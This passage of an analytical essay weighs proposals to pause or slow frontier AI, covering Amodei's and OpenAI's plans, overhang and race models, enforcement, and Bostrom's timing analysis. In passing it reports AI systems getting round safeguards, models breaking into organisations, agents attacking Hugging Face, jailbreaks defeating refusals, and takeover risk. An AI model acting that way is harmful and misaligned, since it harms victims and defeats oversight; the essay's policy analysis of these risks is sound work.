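Amodei wants a compulsory 60-to-90-day wait, which the responsible agency could extend. Mynavi News lists this among five principles he proposes for laws on the most advanced AI. Companies would also have to assess risks before training a frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would get access to the company similar to an employee's. The authorities could stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. Unlike rules that begin at release, checks before internal use would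 help protect the developers' own staff.

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They also proposed that developers be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. The second proposal amounts to requiring a safety case before frontier development continues.

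Altman and Brockman justified their limit by writing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. This reason for caution does not depend on power-seeking and applies even if premise A is false, but it also makes the limit hard to lift by improving alignment alone.

To define the thresholds, they favoured perplexity, used together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then:

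Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose each word from four equally likely ones. A better model has a lower perplexity on the same text.

Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it has drawbacks as a basis for law. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories will struggle to compare their figures and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published because they come from the company's internal code. Perplexity also measures ability, and a very able model may be safer than a weaker one if its developers can monitor it better.

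OpenAI proposes basing the first threshold on monitoring. Models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so developers would have to show that they could monitor a model reliably before going further. Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested that developers agree in advance on the monitoring improvements each threshold would require, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Agreeing in advance would make it harder for a company to lower the standard once it had a valuable new model to sell.

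OpenAI did not explain who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would play. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the limit a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

The main proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | How it ends | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
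| MIRI's draft treaty | Enough states agree | All new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Superintelligence can be built safely, perhaps after decades | Inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption |
| October 2025 Statement | None | Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified |
| Anthropic's former pledge | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Its own models | It has adequate safeguards | Anthropic |
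| OpenAI's September pause | A model got round safeguards | Its own most capable models | It is confident in new safeguards | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | None | Its next model | January, or later if safety falls short | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's waiting period | It finishes training a frontier model | Use of that model to improve later ones | After 14 days | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed wait | A frontier model becomes much more capable | Every company at or near the frontier | After 60 to 90 days, unless extended | A government agency |
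| OpenAI's thresholds | A model is about to pass a threshold | Frontier developers | The developer demonstrates adequate safeguards | Not specified |

### Safe today, unknown tomorrow

A person can believe that today's AI systems are safe in careful hands and still want to slow AI development, because the next system may not be. Mowshowitz holds similar views. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he considers Anthropic's standards for building superintelligence woefully inadequate.

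A rule limiting AI to trained professionals depends on knowing which precautions each new system needs. In aviation, for example, pilots who qualify on one type of aircraft need further training before they fly another. This works because the new aircraft obeys the same physics and its makers know what has changed. AI developers, however, often discover a new model's abilities only after they have trained it. A slowdown gives them time to work out the necessary precautions.

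A delay before pre-training gives a company time to improve its security and training methods, while a wait after training lets staff study the finished model. Neither of Anthropic's two measures can therefore replace the other. Fourteen days is a great improvement on the company's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, but it is short compared with the roughly three months Anthropic took to notice that its models had broken into real organisations.

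A plan to slow AI development also needs a way to move to a halt if AI proves too dangerous. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely (quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Altman and Brockman make a similar promise and write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said exactly what evidence would convince it to stop. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to recognise in time if it can't.

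Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a stop: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. Such a pause would largely remove the worry about authoritarian states. If Amodei still said no, his case would rest on the benefits and on his confidence that developers can build advanced AI safely. His main disagreement with MIRI is about safety, since its researchers think nobody yet knows how to build such AI safely.

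The choice between a slowdown and a halt therefore depends heavily on premise C. If developers couldn't recognise a level 1 system before it became dangerous, a slowdown would only delay the danger, unless they used the extra time to learn how to recognise such a system.

### What levels 3 and 4 would recommend

If AI is at level 3, stopping development would deprive millions of sensible users of better systems to restrain a few reckless or malicious ones. Governments would do better to make access easy, perhaps with a licence for the most hazardous uses, while punishing misuse and strengthening defences against it. Kapoor and Narayanan favour such defences. Developers could also make their models refuse dangerous requests, though jailbreaks sometimes get past these refusals.

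Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that progress on alignment may make misuse worse. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can't depend on a system with its own aims, because it might mislead him or work on something else. A system that reliably does what its user wants would be much more useful to him. Techniques that move AI away from level 1 could therefore make it more dangerous when malicious people use it.

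They don't think this result is inevitable. A developer could in principle align a system with rules that protect everyone, so that it would refuse a murderer's request however clearly he expressed it. But they think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse, and they stress the need for good governance and systems that are harder to manipulate. A pause that ended once a developer proved its model obedient would overlook this danger. Anthropic's proposed tests are better here because they cover biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as loss of control.

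At level 4, a halt, a pause or even a licence would have drawbacks and no safety benefit. But as Crawford noted, changing AI alone would probably not be enough to reach that level. If a model can design a dangerous virus, the world also needs vaccines, early detection and laboratories that check what they are asked to make. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework includes investment in society's ability to withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks. Such investment would be worthwhile at any level of danger, but it takes time. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave the development of security measures as one reason for wanting the option to slow down.

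## Would a halt or a slowdown reduce the risk?

If premises A to C are true, a system nobody could use safely might arrive soon and without warning. A halt would still achieve little if researchers learned nothing useful during it, or if a less careful developer built the system anyway. Premise D is that a halt is feasible and better than the alternatives, including a slowdown.

### What the time would buy

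Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety work takes time. At each stage, researchers must learn how to make the next generation of AI safe before anyone builds it. He hopes AI systems will do most of this research, because human experts are scarce and slow, but he thinks the amount of time those systems have will still matter.

AI help can get safety work done in time only if it speeds up that work more than it speeds up development. Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of AI arrives every 12 months and the safety work it requires takes 18. If AI made all research three times as fast, a generation would arrive every four months and the safety work would take six, so it would still be late. If developers then slowed down and released a generation every eight months, the safety work would be finished with two months to spare.

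Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. Developers then reach each level of capability having done less safety work. Competition also gives them a reason to move people and computers away from safety.

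They add that much safety research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and hidden goals, is useful only if someone can and will halt development when the research finds a danger. Other precautions, such as passing laws and negotiating treaties, are slow, and better AI can't speed them up much.

How long a delay should last depends on what people would do with it. Carlsmith mainly wants time for alignment research, including research done by AI, and he thinks the first few years would be the most valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think people today are clever enough to solve alignment, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced people. Carlsmith expects enhancement to take more than a decade if it means improving biological brains. A three-year pause might therefore help a great deal on Carlsmith's view but hardly at all on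 theirs.

A company that halts or slows down alone can gain only as much time as its lead over its rivals. If it is six months ahead and stops completely, its rivals catch up in six months. If it works at half speed instead, they catch up in 12 months, during which it makes six months' worth of progress. Either way, it gains six months for safety work.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

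Some people oppose a halt or slowdown because they think progress on safety depends on frontier development and might stop without it. The reasons Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give are that results from weak models may not hold for strong ones and that stronger models can do more of the research themselves. Amodei made a similar objection to the 2023 call for a pause, because he thought the models of that time were too primitive for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

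The attack on Hugging Face gives this argument some support. Nobody could have used the models of early 2023 to study how hundreds of agents would plan an attack together. Agents that have done this now exist, but the physicist Surya Ganguli said at a Stanford debate, reported in Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026), that the science of such "societies" of models barely exists. Researchers would therefore have plenty to study if development halted today.

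Researchers would probably learn less each year, though, if they had to keep studying the same models, so the objection is stronger against a halt of several decades than against a two-year pause. It is weakest against a slowdown, which would still produce new models and give researchers more time with each one. Carlsmith prefers an arrangement of this kind, with safety standards that developers must meet again at every new level of capability. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which someone solves alignment for good.

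The drawback is that someone has to build the next model before anyone can study it. An advocate of a halt can agree that researchers would learn more from a stronger model and still think it too dangerous to build. This argument for a slowdown therefore also depends on premise C.

### What happens when a pause ends

Chips, data and methods may keep improving during a pause on training. If they do, the pause creates a capability overhang, and AI may advance very suddenly when training resumes.

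Suppose that governments ban large training runs for four years, while the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. At the end of the ban, a developer with the same budget as before could afford this many times as much computing power:

2^(4/2) = 4

This increase would disappear if governments also kept developers from getting more or better chips. But developers might still find more efficient methods. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve six times in four years, and a developer could then do with one chip what had once taken 64.

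| What improves during a four-year ban on training | Growth in what the same budget can achieve |
|---|---|
| Neither chips nor methods | None |
| Chips only | 4 times |
| Methods only, at the past rate | 64 times |
| Chips, and methods at a third of the past rate | 16 times |
| Chips, and methods at the past rate | 256 times |

The figure in the last row is probably too high, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test new methods, and Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause takes that computing power away. But even the figure in the fourth row is a large jump to make all at once.

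A four-year ban would still delay more capable models even if it created an overhang, a buildup of better chips and methods that developers could use once the ban ended. Without the ban, developers would have had the same chips and methods by then and would have been using them all along. The world would lose the experience of living with the models in between, which might have given warnings, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, and given people time to adapt. An overhang makes a pause harmful only if that experience would have been worth more than four extra years of safety work.

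Governments could reduce the danger by ending the ban gradually, so that a slowdown followed the halt. If they replaced the ban with a limit on computing power, and adjusted that limit so that developers' effective computing power doubled every six months, using up a 256-fold overhang would take eight doublings, or four years. A slowdown from the beginning would build up less of an overhang, because developers would use some of the new chips and methods as they appeared. A halt with a fixed end date and no limits afterwards would be worst, because it would release the whole overhang at once.

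### Would rivals take the lead?

Restraint may also put less careful developers in the lead. Even American companies disagree about whether to slow down. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the employees' statement on pacing, but Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, did not.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a national law could deal with rivalry between companies in one country. A regulator wouldn't need to build AI to require a safety case from every company, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them. He finds rivalry between countries much harder to deal with, because no government has authority over all of them.

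Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that a country should race to build AGI before its rivals. Supporters of racing usually think the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. The table shows how good each outcome would be for one country, first on the pro-racing view and then on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

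| Outcome | Pro-racing view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | 3 | 5 |
| This country races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| This country holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the pro-racing view, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. On the other view, a country does best by holding back if its rival does too.

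Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate a race between the two countries lower because it would raise the risk of several catastrophes, including AI takeover and nuclear war. They also rate racing alone lower because a small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the computers that run it. They rate mutual restraint higher because countries that cooperate could work on safety together and would be less likely to fight.

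But even on their figures, a country that expects its rival to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. They don't say whether a country should race if it is certain its rival will, but reply that no rival is certain to race and that starting to race makes a rival more likely to do the same. They also allow that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which would weaken the case for racing even if the rival were certain to race.

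Carlsmith makes the same point with probabilities. Suppose a country thinks the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has reason to rush too. If the rival isn't, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, which is unlikely to be worth it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together and who will each cooperate if they trust the others to.

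The result changes if leaders think the danger is small. To invent some values, suppose a government rates a world led by its own country at 100, a world of shared power at 70, and extinction at 0. If its rival holds back, the expected values are:

| The government's estimate of extinction risk | If it rushes | If it holds back too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% if it rushes, 10% if neither does | 0.50 × 100 = 50 | 0.90 × 70 = 63 |
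| 5% if it rushes, 1% if neither does | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 0.99 × 70 = 69.3 |

A government that holds the second set of beliefs will rush even if it completely trusts its rival. Carlsmith acknowledges that a country which doesn't believe in the danger may not want an agreement. An agreement to hold back therefore requires leaders on both sides to trust each other and to take the risk seriously.

Some evidence suggests that the race has not yet begun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and that the United States should avoid provoking China. But Chinese companies are close enough to their American rivals to make American leaders nervous. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) describes their models as often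 cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

China responded with hostility to the 2026 calls for a slowdown, but mostly to the proposed limits on chip sales. In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, the ministry wanted countries to promote AI development in an open and inclusive way and to cooperate on governing it.

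This doesn't show whether China would accept a slowdown on equal terms, since Amodei's plan would have kept China behind. The Korea Times reports that President Trump called efforts to slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

Amodei's two requests also conflict to some extent. Limits on chip sales help preserve an American lead, which gives American companies time to slow down without falling behind, but they also give China a reason to see a slowdown as a trick. The limits therefore suit a slowdown by the United States alone better than one by both countries.

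### What inspectors would have to watch

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at The New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks would exempt narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models and use the time to make them more secure. Hendrycks said he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years.

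Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Whether he is right depends on what inspectors would have to watch. Chips are the easiest part, because the most advanced ones depend on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Frontier training also needs large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Monitoring these is more like inspecting nuclear plants than spying on a whole population. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines technical measures that governments could prepare before a coordinated halt.

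Methods are much harder to watch, because a small group can improve them without building anything that a satellite could see. Suppose that the leading developers pause and a secret project with a fraction f of their computing power keeps improving its methods. If those methods halve the computing power it needs every h months, it will catch up after:

h × log₂(1/f) months

Carlsmith gives results for a halving time of 8 months, but the estimate he uses has a range of 5 to 14 months, and the results differ greatly across that range.

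| Secret project's share of the computing power | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

A secret project would probably improve its methods more slowly than a whole industry, but it might also use AI to speed up its research. Either way, a fixed limit on computing power becomes less effective every year. By the earlier calculation, 16 H100 chips would take about four years to complete a training run at the upper limit of MIRI's draft treaty. If methods kept improving at the past rate for four years, the same chips could then match the result in a little over three weeks. The resulting model would be no more capable than models the treaty's designers consider safe, but better methods would also shorten the training of larger and more dangerous ones.

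Inspectors would therefore have to either keep lowering the limit, which would bring smaller and smaller groups of chips under supervision, or police research itself. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing secret research would be extremely frightening, and much worse than what chip inspections require. He compares the problem to the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for years with a huge weapons programme.

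Hodak's objection is weak against a pause of a few years on the largest training runs, but much stronger against a ban meant to last for decades. Hendrycks's proposal would begin as such a pause, but it has no end date, so it could become a decades-long ban. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition controlling chips could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, and possibly for quite a bit longer.

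A full stop is easier to check than a slowdown, since any large training run would break the rules. Checking a slowdown requires people to agree on how fast AI is advancing. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

A slowdown between rival countries would also be difficult if each step needed approval, because inspectors couldn't judge an American safety case without learning how the system worked. American officials would fear that those secrets would reach China. The secrets could also help illegal projects, which would shorten the delay gained from the agreement. A complete halt avoids this problem until someone wants to resume development.

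Inspectors also need governments that will punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals likely to sway a major power, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They also discuss a 2025 plan by Hendrycks and two co-authors, in which countries would deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. If cyberattacks failed, the remaining threat would be a missile strike, and one country might attack because it wrongly believed another was cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether this plan would be more likely than a race to lead to nuclear war.

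Carlsmith worries most that restraint might concentrate power. If a single international project did all the permitted research, or one country enforced the rules by military superiority, whoever was in charge might abuse that position. He doesn't think this rules out restraint, because an unrestrained race could concentrate power too. But the risk is a reason to prefer inspectors who don't build AI themselves, though neutral inspectors are hard to find when the competitors are countries.

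### Acting alone or together

Some of these objections apply only when one company or country restrains itself while the rest carry on, and others become serious only when many countries act together.

| Objection | Acting alone | International agreement |
|---|---|---|
| There is too little time for safety work | Serious: the time ends when the lead does | Less serious: the time lasts as long as the agreement |
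| Safety research needs stronger models | Applies, unless rivals let outsiders study theirs | Applies, especially to a long halt |
| A pause causes a sudden jump | Weak: others keep building the models in between | Serious, unless the pause ends gradually |
| Rivals take the lead | Serious | Applies to countries that cheat or stay out |
| Enforcement is too intrusive | Doesn't apply to voluntary restraint | Serious, and more so every year |

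A government that bans frontier AI development must enforce the ban at home while foreign rivals carry on. Cappelen and colleagues point out that countries without a ban could expect much faster economic growth, which would tempt the others to drop theirs. They were discussing a ban prompted by workers who had lost their jobs to AI, but the point applies equally to one prompted by fear of an AI takeover.

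An agreement also becomes harder to reach the longer governments wait. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI altogether as chips spread, methods improve and developers release dangerous models that nobody can recall. He thinks governments may not know when they have lost it. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy relies on it. These are reasons to prepare inspections and chip controls now, even for people who don't yet want to use them. Infobae reported that Ganguli and two Stanford colleagues agreed in September 2026 that neither companies nor governments were really able to slow AI development.

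Acting alone can still make an agreement more likely. Carlsmith thinks that if the situation is a stag hunt, credible signs that one side is willing to hold back could encourage a rival to hold back too. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks gives safety researchers little extra time, but it might serve as such a sign if outsiders, including Chinese ones, could check that it happened.

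## How likely must a takeover be to justify the cost of delay?

Advanced AI might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year, so a halt or slowdown could lead to more deaths from disease even if it made a takeover less likely. Premise D, that a halt is better than the alternatives, is true only if the reduction in risk outweighs the benefits people lose by waiting.

### The break-even point

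A delay is worth its cost when:

fall in the probability of takeover × what a takeover would destroy > benefits lost through the delay

The simplest way to compare the two sides is to count lives. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that success with advanced AI would end nearly all deaths at once, that a takeover would kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay would then mean that about 0.75 per cent of humanity died who could have been saved, so it would have to cut the probability of takeover by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. A two-year delay would have to cut it by about 1.5 points, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 10 per cent to 7, but not if it reduced it only to 9.

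Strictly, deaths during a delay count against the delay only if AI would have prevented them. At a takeover risk of 10 per cent, the threshold is therefore 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68 percentage points.

Other assumptions move the threshold much further. The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Assumption | Fall in risk needed from a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would end nearly all deaths at once | 0.75 points |
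| AI would end nearly all deaths, but ten years later, and each year of waiting makes a death count 3% less | 0.56 points |
| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI would cure diseases but not ageing, so a cured patient gains 10 years, while a takeover costs the average person 50 | 0.15 points |
| AI would end nearly all deaths at once, but a takeover would also prevent the lives of ten future people for each person now alive | 0.07 points |

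If cures reached patients ten years after AI succeeded, delaying AI by a year would still delay the cures by a year, and roughly as many people would die because of the delay as if the cures had followed immediately. The ten-year lag lowers the probability of takeover needed to justify the delay only if later deaths count for less, or if ordinary medicine would have found some of the cures in the meantime.

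Counting future generations makes the most difference, because a takeover could prevent their lives while a delay would only postpone them. If a thousand future people counted for each person alive today, the reduction in risk needed to justify each year of delay would be less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A takeover might instead leave many people alive but powerless, and someone who thought this half as bad as everyone's death would require twice the reduction.

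### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom (2026) analyses this trade-off in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is wrong because it treats doing nothing as safe, when about 170,000 people die every day. His paper takes a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist.

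He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and at that death rate people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

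(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then lets the world wait while safety research reduces the risk. Before launch, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 2.5 per cent a year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years. After a successful launch, the rate falls to m₁, about 0.07 per cent. The risk from AI starts at p and falls by a fixed proportion g each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best time to wait is:

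t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. It yields these waiting times:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

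A long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research is fairly slow. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is extremely slow, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the early years. The world's actual death rate is less than a third of that, because most people are still fairly young. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, using a death rate of 0.75 per cent lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people would age during the delay, but still many times the model's 8 months.

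In Bostrom's analysis, caring less about the distant future usually makes waiting more attractive, because it reduces the value of very long lives. An aversion to gambling with the life one already has also favours waiting. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, people should be more impatient. He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than the young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch.

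His most important complication concerns when to wait, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to move fastest in the weeks and months after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In many versions of the model, the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years, and it can even be worth speeding up development beforehand.

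In one version, researchers also test the system as they improve it, launching it soon if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it fails. He assumes the tests are crude and can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. The tests still help, provided that whoever is in charge will act on the results.

This plan assumes that developers can contain a finished AGI before deploying it. Agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, so a pause between building and deployment might come too late.

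### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, and Bostrom's argument gives people of that age more reason than most to hurry, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Some critics object mainly to the 97 per cent figure. They think that hardly anyone would accept a 97 per cent chance of everyone's death for a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, and that people care about things the model leaves out, such as their children's lives and the survival of the world they know. These are good reasons not to treat the figure as an acceptable risk, but Bostrom doesn't claim that it is one. He writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and in a preface to the LessWrong version he advises readers not to fixate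 on the numbers. He had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it for future work that he might never do.

Another criticism is that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely medicine is to achieve a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. He accepts that such a breakthrough would greatly reduce what people lose by waiting. If they became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they would lose less from a 50-year delay than they now lose from a 10-year delay.

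Bostrom also lists ways that a pause could backfire. People might pause too early, decide that it was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the armed forces. A brief pause could become a permanent ban. He finds a pause more attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to pause, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

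Critics answer that many of these describe a failed pause, such as one that rivals ignore, and don't count against a successful one. That is true, but a government can't be sure in advance that a pause will succeed. It has to account for the chance of failure when deciding whether to attempt one, just as Bostrom has to account for the chance that a rushed launch goes wrong.

### Pausing electricity in 1880

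A delay would hold back more than medical progress. Some simple economic models predict that AI able to replace human labour would make the economy grow ten times as fast or more. AI would then be behind most new inventions and improvements in living standards, and pausing it would be like pausing electricity in 1880. One objection to a pause is therefore that it would soon hold back almost all technological progress, although its supporters often say they favour technology in general and make an exception only for AI.

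Suppose AI raised annual growth from 2 to 20 per cent. A one-year pause would replace a year of fast growth with a year of slow growth. For as long as the fast growth continued afterwards, the world would be about 15 per cent poorer than it would have been without the pause. That is a very large cost, although it would matter less as people became richer.

The comparison is less helpful for judging the benefits of a pause. Electricity in 1880 could kill people, but it couldn't take over the world, so pausing it would have removed much less risk. People could also keep using existing AI during a pause on frontier development, and this might drive a good deal of growth as companies put it into robots and other products. How much is uncertain, because a pause that limited chips would slow robotics too. If AI will account for more and more growth, a pause will cost more each year that governments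 put it off, so anyone who expects to need one has a reason to want it early.

A more radical version of the objection is that a takeover would not destroy everything of value. Farming destroyed the world of many hunter-gatherer tribes, but history continued without them, and it might also continue among digital minds without humanity. Someone who accepts this will want a much larger reduction in risk before agreeing to a delay. Most people would not accept it, and it also depends on the AI systems that replaced humanity having experiences and lives worth caring about, which they might not have.

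### Could faster growth make the world safer?

Some economists think faster progress might reduce the danger in the long run. As people grow richer, another purchase adds less to their happiness, but another year of life remains just as valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on health and safety. In a 2020 paper that Bostrom summarises, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might raise the annual risk but get humanity through this period sooner.

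Some invented figures show how this could work. If humanity faced a 1 per cent risk of destruction every year for 50 years, its chance of survival would be:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

If faster growth raised the yearly risk to 1.5 per cent but halved the length of the period, its chance would be:

0.985²⁵ ≈ 69%

This argument works for dangers that continue year after year, such as nuclear war. The fear of AI takeover is mostly about a single step, building the first system that nobody can control. Reaching that step sooner doesn't make it safer, and it leaves less time to prepare. Charles Jones also showed in 2016 that the same growing preference for safety can make it best to restrain growth.

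*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other catastrophes that humanity is exposed to while it waits to build superintelligence, and that superintelligence might prevent. In the model, waiting makes sense as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than the other dangers add. If those dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by only about 0.1 percentage points. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept still higher risks, as in Bostrom's model.

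### What the experts' numbers cover

All these calculations need a probability, and experts' estimates differ more than a hundredfold, partly because they concern different events.

The research group AI Impacts has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. In the latest survey, respondents estimated the chance that future AI progress would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median estimate was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. The median had been 5 per cent a year earlier. These estimates cover more than AI systems that seek power, since a dictator armed with AI might also cause such a loss.

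AI Impacts surveyed the researchers in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied. The survey also probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because AI Impacts drew its list from journals and conferences where they now publish less.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of AISI, puts the danger far higher. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI that is smarter than people. He doesn't claim the number is precise and uses it to show that several basic questions about AI are still open. It covers only outcomes in which everyone dies, so a takeover that left some people alive would be an additional risk. He wants development to pause now.

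Paul Christiano helped invent a widely used method of training AI on human feedback. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he also puts the chance of takeover at a coin flip, if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

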